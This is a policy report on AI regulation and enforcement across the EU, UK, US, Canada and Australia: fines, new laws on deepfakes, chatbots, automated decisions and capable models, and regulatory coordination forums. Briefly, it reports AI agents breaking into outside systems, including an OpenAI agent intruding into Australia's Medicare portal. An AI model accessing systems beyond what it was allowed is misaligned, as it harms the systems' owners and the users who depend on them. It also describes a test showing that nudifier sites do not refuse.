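A court can annul a regulator's fine even when it agrees with most of the regulator's case. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 over targeted advertising, and the country's Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026. The court still agreed that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis and had not given people proper information, according to CNPD (2026).

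After the CNPD's decision, the EU Court of Justice made clear that an authority can fine a company only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The CNPD had not properly examined this, so it has to reconsider the penalty. Amazon had already complied with the order to change its practices before the court heard the case.

The ruling affects any GDPR fine on an AI company, although the case was not about AI. A developer could argue that it honestly misunderstood how an old law applied to a new technology, but that argument will become harder to make as authorities publish more guidance on training and chatbots.

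### Slower than the products

Large investigations generally take years, even before any appeal.

| Authority | Case | Investigation began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's DPC | Meta's 2018 data breach | 2018 | €251 million fine in December 2024, under appeal |
| Luxembourg's CNPD | Amazon's targeted advertising | 2019 | €746 million fine in July 2021, annulled in March 2026 |
| FTC | OkCupid's transfer of photos | 2019 | Settlement in March 2026, no payment |
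| Italy's Garante | ChatGPT's launch | March 2023 | €15 million fine in November 2024, annulled in March 2026 |

The Irish authority's inquiry numbers appear to include the year and month each case began. If so, eight of its largest decisions took from about 18 months to six years, with a median of just over three years. The authority also handles a growing number of smaller cases. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

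AI companies replace their products much faster than regulators and courts decide cases. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with a model called GPT-3.5. OpenAI had replaced that model in ChatGPT by July 2024, four months before the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, decided its case about the launch. OpenAI then introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, before the Rome court ruled. An order to delete GPT-3.5 at the end of the Italian case would have destroyed a model that ChatGPT no longer used.

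A slow decision can still be useful if the company continues the practice in later products. OpenAI still needed a legal basis for training GPT-5, and a clear ruling on GPT-3.5 would have applied to much the same question. A decision about a particular feature loses its value more quickly, because the company may have removed or redesigned the feature before the regulator decides.

### Whether fines are the right measure

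Some observers think critics focus too much on fines. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the European investigations of ChatGPT with pushing OpenAI to set up an office in Europe, appoint a data protection officer and publish a European privacy policy, none of which required a final fine. The Garante's ban changed ChatGPT within weeks, and Meta and X paused training on Europeans' posts without being fined for it. Amazon's compliance also supports this view, because users benefited from the change even though the fine was not upheld.

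Bans and promises deal mainly with future conduct. Amazon has changed its advertising, but it will keep whatever it earned from the unlawful version unless the CNPD imposes a new fine. A company that expects this has a reason to launch first and fix problems once a regulator intervenes.

Companies may also be more willing to negotiate if they believe a large fine is possible. It is hard to tell how much this matters in Ireland, where Meta has cooperated over AI training while contesting more than €2 billion in older fines. Meta may have cooperated to avoid a court order that would delay its product in Europe. If so, the regulator gained more influence from its power to stop the training than from its power to fine, and Ireland's record of collecting fines is weak evidence of how well its talks with AI companies work.

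## Where new laws were written for AI

Slow fines and untested remedies have given legislators a reason to write laws specifically for AI. By December 2026 they had passed such laws on sexual deepfakes, companion chatbots, automated decisions and the most capable models. Some of these laws cover conduct that general statutes already forbid, so they may not all have been needed.

A new law was necessary if the general statutes did not cover the harm, worked too slowly to help the people affected, or left regulators without an effective remedy for a breach they could prove. A necessary law can still achieve nothing if nobody enforces it, and most of these laws have a very short record.

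### Intimate images

Suppose a student in Lyon uses a free website to make a fake nude of a classmate and posts it on a small forum hosted abroad. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that the GDPR already forbids this, because nobody has a legal basis for using the classmate's data this way. But the classmate would have to find the picture, complain to the French data protection authority and wait for it to trace an anonymous operator. The Digital Services Act (DSA) would not help her much either, since its strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Neither law sets a fixed deadline for removing the picture.

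In September 2026 Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, including about one in six of the women. Only eight of the 50, all women, had a manipulated picture online at the time. Many of the others appeared on pages that put their portrait beside a link to a "nudifier" tool, or in search results for pages that no longer worked.

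The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a way to report them. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The act also lets the FTC seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation, even from a company with no previous order against it.

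The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the duty took effect. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to report sites that missed the deadline. The agency does not appear to have brought a case under the act by early December. The act gives platforms a reason to remove too much. They are not liable for taking down a lawful picture in good faith, and the act gives the person who posted it no way to object.

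The act also does not ban the tools or advertisements for them. A group of senators cited research by AI Forensics in a November letter to Meta, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026). The research linked 444 apps to more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January. Some of the apps looked harmless to anyone who opened them directly, including app store reviewers, but offered sexual deepfakes to users who arrived from a Facebook or Instagram advertisement. Meta said it had identified just over 3,000 advertisements linked to the network and had already removed most of them.

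The UK has concentrated on the people who make fake intimate images. Sharing one was already an offence, but making one of an adult was not, and data protection law generally exempts what people do for purely personal purposes. Since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal to create such an image without consent or, as Ofcom points out, to ask someone else to create it. This filled a gap, but the police still have to find out about images that may never leave someone's phone, and no national figures on prosecutions appear to be public.

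Before the change, regulators had to use less suitable laws. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the company behind one nudification site £50,000 for failing to check its users' ages. The fine was meant to protect children who might visit the site, not the women whose photographs its users uploaded.

### The first days of the EU ban

The EU amended its 2024 AI Act to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may supply or use an AI system in the EU that makes realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing them in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. From the same date, providers of existing systems also had to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that other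 software can read (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), though a hidden label will not do much for someone whose classmates recognise her in a fake nude.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that the person in the photo had consented. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman who did not exist. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began to undress her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

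The test was ethical, but it could not prove that the sites had broken the ban, because the ban protects only identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to the sites' systems or a legal way to test them with photographs that real people have donated.

One day is too short to judge the ban, but some authorities were not ready for it. Austria had not named an authority to enforce it, according to a statement by the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's AI Office was only five months old. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that one of the ten sites, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed.

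The ban may work better against the companies that nudifiers depend on than against nudifier operators, many of whom are anonymous or outside the EU and so as hard to fine as Clearview. Apple, Google and Meta have European offices and a lot to lose. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission asked all three, on the day the ban began to apply, how they keep such apps off their services. But it asked under the DSA, which it could have done without the new ban.

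The wording also leaves out some of the harm. Many of the pictures Grok made of real people showed them in bikinis or underwear, which may not count as showing their intimate parts. The US act has a similar limit, while the British offence can cover pictures of people in underwear. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and could use the guidelines to explain which pictures are covered.

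A broader ban could also cover ordinary image editors, since they can produce nudity too. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI asked a federal court to block it. Masnick, who founded Techdirt, thinks nudification apps deserve to be shunned but called the Minnesota law overbroad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". No ruling appears to be public.

### Companion chatbots

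General law only partly covers dangerous chatbots. In a case like Florida's against OpenAI, a judge would have to work out what a safer design is. A legislature can instead decide in advance what a chatbot has to do, which would make a breach much easier to prove.

California's companion chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the company must tell them they are not. The company must also have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

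These duties are fairly modest. If ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help, as OpenAI says, a law that only required referrals would probably have made little difference to him. The duty to prevent harmful content goes further, but each company designs its own procedure. The rules for minors apply only if the company knows the user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025 because he feared it would keep minors from using chatbots altogether.

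New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reminders for adults as well. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that violates it. Connecticut has also passed a law on companion chatbots. No court appears to have ruled against a company under any of the three laws. The states' main cases against chatbot companies still rely on their older consumer protection laws, partly because much of the alleged harm happened before the new laws took effect.

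The UK's Online Safety Act does not cover some standalone chatbots. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Ofcom does not appear to have used any such power against a standalone chatbot yet.

### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The EU brought ChatGPT under stricter rules without passing a new law. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT creates, including risks to minors and to users' mental health.

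The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of that function, more than three times the threshold. But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that ChatGPT often answers without searching, and that it is unclear whether the duties cover those conversations. The Commission similarly designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service.

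When a teenager asks ChatGPT to find a news story about eating disorders, the DSA's duties apply to the search. They might not apply if she then talks to it about her weight for two hours, though the conversation is probably the greater risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that chat could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its assessment. This seems sensible, because users see one product and can move between searching and chatting without noticing.

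Even if the duties cover only search, they will make OpenAI easier for outsiders to check. It must undergo independent audits, keep a public record of the advertisements it shows and give approved researchers access to data. State attorneys general can demand internal documents too, but only after opening an investigation. The Commission has not yet had a chance to enforce any of these duties against ChatGPT, so it is too early to say whether the designation has made conversations safer.

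### New York City's hiring audits

The general statutes on automated decisions cover most of the harm, but their remedies depend on people knowing that software assessed them and being able to compare their treatment with other people's. New York City tried to meet both conditions with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on software to choose candidates must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the software.

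The auditor calculates how often the software selects each group. If it advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's rate is 0.7 times the men's. Federal guidelines treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the city's law only requires the employer to publish the ratio, not to fix the software or stop using it. The published ratio could help a rejected candidate sue.

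Researchers at Cornell University and other institutions checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audit results from only 18. They could not tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law. The city's rules cover an employer only if the software's output counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and doesn't have to publish its reasons if it decides it isn't.

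The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had received two complaints about hiring software in roughly two years. It had found one apparent breach among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The city's helpline also failed to direct three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the right place.

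Fines start at $500 and reach $1,500 for repeat violations, although each day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer with a poor audit result may reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the fine. The city's reliance on complaints further weakened the incentive to comply, because the law was meant to help candidates who did not know that software had rejected them.

### Colorado, California and the EU's delay

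Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems and to assess the systems' effects. The state postponed the law, then replaced it on 14 May 2026 before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions.

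Colorado and California treat human involvement differently. Suppose a Denver landlord's software gives an applicant 58 points out of 100, and a manager sees the score and turns her down. Colorado's law applies if the score had more than a trivial influence on the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules would exempt the landlord if the manager understood the score, considered other relevant information and had the authority to decide differently. Companies in California can avoid the rules by giving a person a real role in the decision, which may be a good result if the person does the job properly.

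In Colorado the landlord would have 30 days to tell the applicant what part the software played. She would not have to suspect anything first, which fixes a serious weakness of the European rules. She could ask for a human review and correct factual errors, such as an eviction that never happened, but she could not correct the score itself, because the law excludes predictions and opinions. She also would not learn whether the software rejects more Black applicants than white ones. The 2024 law would have done more about that by making companies look for discrimination themselves.

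Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a breach. If an applicant was refused a flat, someone else will probably be living in it by then. The attorney general held a hearing on detailed rules on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the state had suspended enforcement after xAI challenged the earlier law in April.

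The EU's rules would be the most demanding, but they do not apply yet. Its AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they score people for credit, choose job applicants or decide on public benefits. Their developers must test them, check their training data for bias, keep records and make sure people can supervise them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

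Legislators delayed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were not ready, which is a fair reason because developers need to know what counts as adequate testing. But someone who applies for a loan in early 2027 will still depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which mostly helps after a refusal. The high-risk rules are meant to ensure that faulty systems are found before they make thousands of decisions, and general law has no good substitute for that.

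### The most capable models

No general statute clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion sooner than it did. California and the EU had reporting laws in force by then, but neither was written for that kind of incident.

California's law on the most capable models has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But only a few kinds of event qualify as critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI probably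 did not have to report it.

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for failing to do so. These incidents include serious harm to health or property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code, which most large developers have signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. It is doubtful whether the reporting duty covers an agent that OpenAI used only internally, because the duty generally applies to models that a company has put on the EU market.

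Neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, although California's emergency office and the Commission might learn about the intrusion. Services Australia needed to know that its portal had a weakness, and a report to the California office would have helped only if somebody there had passed it on.

The duty to follow a published safety framework may prove more useful. California's attorney general would only have to show that a company did not follow its framework, without meeting the test for deception. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied it. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case, and the European Commission does not appear to have announced any fines under the equivalent EU rules.

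Illinois has since gone further by requiring independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could look for incidents that a developer missed or chose not to report, which would reduce the developer's incentive not to look for them.

### The case against new laws

This record gives some support to Ferguson's view that governments should enforce existing law before adding more. The FTC has also proposed that federal law might override some state AI rules. New laws cost companies money even when nobody enforces them, because lawyers have to work out which definitions apply in each state. Regulators also have to write guidance and hire staff, which can take time from cases they could bring under existing law.

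| Law | Applies from | Public enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring audits | July 2023 | Two complaints in about two years; the agency found one apparent breach among 32 companies |
| EU duties for the most capable models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No known fine |
| New York's companion chatbot law | November 2025 | No known judgment |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | No known judgment |
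| California's law on the most capable models | January 2026 | No known case |
| UK offence of creating intimate images | February 2026 | No known national figures |
| Take It Down Act's removal duty | May 2026 | Warnings to a dozen sites, no known FTC case |
| EU nudification ban | December 2026 | Questions to Apple, Google and Meta under the DSA |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
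| EU high-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028 | Not yet in force |

Most of these laws are too recent for the lack of cases to mean much, and some companies may be complying. New York City's law, however, has been in force for more than three years. More time would not fix its problems, because the city let employers decide whether the law covered them and then waited for complaints from people who were unlikely to notice a breach.

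The argument about duplication is strongest for the EU's nudification ban. Shultz and colleagues say the GDPR's problem is enforcement, yet they also want the EU to enforce the new ban fully and extend it. These positions are compatible because a ban on the tool lets an authority act before anyone has found a picture of herself. But if an authority could not trace an anonymous operator under the GDPR, a second law with higher fines will not help it find one. Duties on app stores, payment companies and hosting providers would probably help more.

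The objection that new AI laws duplicate older ones is weaker against a 48-hour deadline or a duty to report incidents, because the general statutes contain nothing equivalent. The objection is also weaker because older laws often depend on newer ones. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification sites under California's general law on unfair competition, and by the middle of 2025 ten of the sites had closed or blocked Californians. That law lets authorities sue businesses for breaking other laws, and the ones the city relied on included recent laws against deepfake pornography.

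## Whether coordination forums closed the gaps

Even when a law covers a harm, several regulators may share responsibility for it, or each may expect another to act. Many regulators have joined coordination forums, standing groups where they share information or align their work. The forums have no enforcement powers of their own.

The forums could help with three kinds of gap. One regulator may lack power over a case that another could take, as when a privacy regulator can act on a chatbot but an online safety regulator can't. A case can also be missed between countries, as the launch of ChatGPT may have been when OpenAI's cases moved to Ireland. And regulators can publish advice about a practice for years without acting against the companies that ignore it.

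Most coordination forums have mainly published documents, rather than sharing evidence, dividing cases among their members or helping them issue orders. Regulators have achieved more through joint investigations and lawsuits, in which they use their own powers together.

| Group | Members | Main results on AI | Orders against AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Four UK regulators | Advice to 20 businesses, research | None |
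| ChatGPT taskforce | EU data protection authorities | Shared questionnaire, preliminary views | None |
| Global Privacy Assembly | Privacy authorities worldwide | Joint statements | None |
| 2024 competition statement | EU, UK and US authorities | Shared principles | None |
| Canadian joint investigations | Federal and provincial privacy regulators | Findings against Clearview and OpenAI | Provincial orders against Clearview |
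| Coalitions of US attorneys general | Up to nearly every state | Warnings, lawsuits, settlements | Binding settlements, such as those with RealPage's landlords |

### The UK's advice service

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has brought together the ICO, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) since 2020. It works on the gaps between the areas they regulate. Its stated purpose is "coherent, informed and responsive regulation" of the digital economy, according to Slaughter and May's *New one-stop shop for UK AI and digital regulation*.

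In April 2024 the DRCF launched a free advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, as a one-year pilot (DRCF, 2024). A company with a new AI or digital product could send a question that concerned at least two of the four regulators and get a single informal answer. One start-up asked whether its method of checking users' ages would satisfy both online safety and data protection rules.

Whittaker reports in *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* that the Hub received 30 applications, answered nine in full and partly helped another 11. It also published eight anonymised case studies so that other companies could use the advice. In *Regulation isn't a roadblock* (2025), Jones, the DRCF's chief executive, says the service saved companies from approaching each regulator separately. One applicant told the DRCF that the Hub had raised questions the company had not known to ask.

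These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from the DRCF's own review and a few satisfied applicants. No independent evaluation appears to be public. Twenty businesses is a small number for a government-funded service run by four national regulators. Most were at an early stage, so the Hub had little contact with the large developers behind most of the harms that regulators have pursued. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has reviewed products from several of these developers.

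The DRCF replaced the pilot in October 2025 with a service that focuses on one topic at a time. The first topic was AI agents, and the DRCF asked for views on the regulatory challenges and opportunities they create, according to A&O Shearman's *UK DRCF launches new Thematic Innovation Hub* (2025). This was a good choice, since agents from four large developers broke into outside systems the following year. But the victims of those intrusions would not have learned what had happened from a service that advises companies on request.

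The forum's members also exchange methods for finding breaches. SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* describes a CMA model that scans websites for drip pricing, in which sellers reveal unavoidable charges late in a purchase. The FCA has tested language models for detecting "sludge", or needless obstacles for customers trying to do things such as cancel a service. This work may prove more useful to the public than the Hub, because it could help regulators find breaches themselves, whereas New York City waited for complaints under its hiring law.

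The best sign that DRCF members can divide a case came during the Grok scandal. *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that on 3 February 2026 Ofcom explained why it could not investigate the standalone chatbot over illegal images, and that the ICO opened a case covering both X and xAI the same day. The companies therefore knew fairly early which regulator was examining what. But there is no public evidence that the forum itself arranged this, and ten months later neither regulator appears to have reached a decision on the images.

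Australia and Canada have similar forums. Australia's brings together its competition, privacy, online safety and media regulators, and has published papers on language models and on models that handle images and sound. In Canada, the competition, privacy and broadcasting regulators set up a forum in 2023 and made AI an early priority. Neither forum appears to have divided an AI case among its members or produced an order. Their meetings may help officials recognise when a case belongs to another regulator, but outsiders cannot check this because the meetings are private.

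### The ChatGPT taskforce

When Italy blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI had no lead authority, so each national authority could investigate it separately. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set up a taskforce two weeks later to help the authorities cooperate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Established EDPB ChatGPT TaskForce regarding potential enforcement actions*.

The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce could not decide cases. The *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists three duties under a mandate from January 2024: to exchange information about OpenAI, coordinate the authorities' public statements about their cases, and "swiftly" identify the issues that needed a common approach. The report came out in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce began.

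Some of the report's views were fairly specific. According to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the report said that OpenAI could not use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for its own GDPR compliance, and that warning people about false answers was not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. It also suggested limiting training data, for example by leaving out public social media profiles.

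The taskforce also wrote a questionnaire for authorities to send to OpenAI. This was probably its most practical achievement, because the company could prepare one set of answers and the authorities could compare them. But the taskforce's report had little authority. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *93rd Plenary meeting* (2024), the chair said it would not count as a report by the Board, which was "mainly providing a platform" for the national authorities. Each remained free to reach its own conclusions.

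One footnote, as Cross-Border Data Forum points out, said that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing breaches to OpenAI's new lead authority in Ireland. Six months later Italy fined OpenAI for breaches it considered finished, and a Rome court then annulled the fine because it thought Italy should have sent those to Ireland too. The taskforce had brought the Italian and Irish authorities together at the right time, but it had no power to decide which of them should take the case. The GDPR lets the Board settle some disputes about which authority is competent, but nobody appears to have asked it to settle this one.

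About a year after the taskforce started, most of the authorities voted against extending its work to other generative AI tools, according to Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’*. But in February 2025, two weeks after Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, the EDPB (2025) widened the taskforce's remit to AI enforcement in general and said it would create a "quick response team" for urgent matters. About a dozen authorities still investigated DeepSeek separately, and neither group appears to have produced a joint decision on any chatbot.

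### Four Canadian regulators investigate OpenAI

After ChatGPT launched, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated OpenAI jointly, instead of running four separate investigations and sharing information about them. They began in spring 2023, took written evidence from the company, interviewed its employees and tested its models. They published their joint findings on 6 May 2026, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

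All four accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More than 99% of the information in the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics and where children post.

OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected this because some of the information was sensitive and few people at the time would have expected a company to train a chatbot on their posts. Quebec's regulator, applying a different law, found that OpenAI had not adequately documented how it had informed people or obtained consent where required. Canada therefore has a reasoned finding on whether OpenAI's early training was lawful. The closest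 European equivalent was Italy's finding that OpenAI had not identified an adequate legal basis for training, but the Rome court annulled that decision.

The investigation also seems to have changed OpenAI's practices. The company introduced new safeguards, at least some of them in response to the regulators' preliminary report. It now filters its training data to mask details such as names and phone numbers. It also promised to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account, before they type anything, that it may train on their conversations. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists this and several other commitments, all due within six months. Those deadlines passed in early November. OpenAI has to send the regulators quarterly progress reports, but these do not appear to be public.

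The four regulators agreed on most of the facts but not on whether OpenAI had done enough. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because models built on scraped data still broke the law under their consent rules. Quebec considered some issues conditionally resolved, but not consent.

The joint investigation took three years, and by the time it ended OpenAI had retired the models in question. The provincial regulators can issue binding orders, as they did against Clearview after an earlier joint investigation, but no order against OpenAI appears to be public. Joint findings also do not guarantee compliance. The UK and Australian regulators investigated Clearview together too, before issuing separate decisions, and neither has confirmed that Clearview deleted the pictures of its country's residents.

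The Canadian regulators answered a question that the European taskforce had only discussed. Their job was easier in one respect, because there were only four of them and no lead authority took over halfway through. But they had to apply four different laws, while the European authorities applied only one.

### Statements with many signatures

The Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of privacy authorities, covers many more countries. After the Grok scandal, its enforcement working group coordinated the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), which 61 authorities signed. They called on developers to build strong safeguards, explain what their systems can do, remove harmful images quickly and give children extra protection.

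The statement named neither Grok nor X, and it set no deadlines. It was dated 23 February, almost six weeks after xAI had extended its restrictions to every version of Grok, so it cannot have caused those restrictions. No US authority signed it, although the companies were American and US courts could most easily enforce an order against them.

The signatories said they "aim to share information on their approaches", as far as their laws allow. That is a weaker commitment than promising to share evidence about a particular company. Canada, the UK and Ireland signed, and all three were already investigating Grok. They could have asked xAI for the same records, tested the tool together and applied their own laws, as the Canadian regulators did with ChatGPT. They do not seem to have reported sharing any evidence.

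An earlier statement achieved a little more because its signatories followed it up. In August 2023, 12 privacy authorities told social media companies that they had to protect their users' public information from scrapers. They sent the statement to the largest platforms, discussed the companies' replies, and published further expectations in October 2024. These efforts put pressure on the sites that scrapers copy from, but did nothing to make a scraper such as Clearview delete the data it had already collected.

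In July 2024 the European Commission, the CMA, the US Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement warning that a few companies might come to control the chips, data and expertise needed for AI. They supported fair dealing, choice, and products that work with those of competitors, and said each authority would continue to make its own decisions.

The authorities then examined AI partnerships separately. The FTC published a study of them in January 2025, and in March the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. By then, three of the four officials who signed the statement had left office. When Meta announced that it would shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp, the Italian and Brazilian authorities, which had not signed the statement, were the first two to order it to stop.

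### Attorneys general as joint plaintiffs

American state attorneys general also issue many joint letters. But each attorney general can sue under state law, so a coalition of states can sue together if a company ignores its letter. In large cases, a few offices usually lead the investigation and the others contribute staff, money or just their signatures.

Joint enforcement by states has produced much stronger results than the forums. Nearly every state joined the child safety settlement with Meta, which brought design changes as well as money. A single state might have had trouble paying for years of litigation against a company of Meta's size. In the RealPage case, the states worked with the Justice Department, and nine of them obtained separate payments from landlords.

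Joining a coalition does not commit a state to suing. Of the 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI about Grok in January 2026, only Virginia's and Oregon's are known to have sued by early December. Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day in October, each in its own courts. Suing separately lets each state use its strongest law, but judges could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot, and OpenAI will have to defend itself eight times.

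### When the law requires cooperation

EU competition law gives regulators legal powers to cooperate. National authorities and the Commission can exchange confidential documents and use them as evidence. The law also determines which authority takes a case that both want, so the WhatsApp investigation could pass from the Italian authority to the Commission without a gap.

The GDPR also gives authorities some power over each other. In December 2020 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to explain properly how it used people's data. Other authorities objected, and in 2021 the Board issued a binding decision requiring Ireland to reconsider the amount. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million. Other authorities can use this procedure only after the lead authority produces a draft decision, so they cannot use it to address the launch of ChatGPT unless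 Ireland decides to pursue the case.

EU law does much less to help regulators in different fields work together. In July 2026 the EDPB (2026) asked the Commission to propose a clear legal basis for these regulators to share information, including confidential information. Its chair, Anu Talus, also mentioned "practical challenges" (Figueiredo, 2026, *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says*). Suppose a privacy authority finds internal emails showing that a company knew its chatbot was giving children sexual content. The authority might be unsure whether it could pass them to the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. If it didn't, those officials would have to demand the same emails themselves.

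The EU Court of Justice partly dealt with this problem in 2023, when it held that a competition authority examining a company's GDPR compliance must consult the data protection authority and respect its decisions. The Commission and the EDPB have also drafted joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Markets Act, and have agreed to write some on competition law, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB summarises conference on cross-regulatory cooperation in the EU*. The guidelines should reduce contradictory rulings, but a regulator will still need a legal basis to share a confidential file.

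At the same July meeting, the data protection authorities said they wanted to use joint operations more often. They also discussed letting an authority that receives a complaint lend resources to the lead authority. This would suit AI cases because Ireland is the lead authority for many of the companies, and the EDPB says AI is making complaints more numerous and complex everywhere.

### Whether consistent advice is enough

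Supporters can fairly say that the forums were never supposed to issue orders. The DRCF's chair praised the Hub in the 2024/25 annual report for "providing clarity to businesses" whose products concern several regulators. Consistent guidance and fewer conflicting demands can help the public too, since a small company that understands the rules is more likely to follow them. The Hub's case studies and the taskforce's questionnaire provide some support for this view.

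But many conflicting demands come from the laws themselves. Canada's federal regulator is now conditionally satisfied with OpenAI's safeguards, while two provincial regulators consider its use of scraped data unlawful. Those regulators had worked together on the same evidence for three years, so a forum that mainly holds meetings and writes papers is unlikely to remove such a conflict. Removing it would take legislation. The FTC and the state attorneys general also disagree about whether a developer deceives people by adjusting its model to comply with state law, and more meetings would probably not change either side's mind.

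Companies can also ignore clear guidance. In December 2023 Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy authorities published joint principles for generative AI. One example they gave of a probably unacceptable use was creating intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Two years later xAI added its Edit Image button to pictures on X without adequate safeguards against such images.
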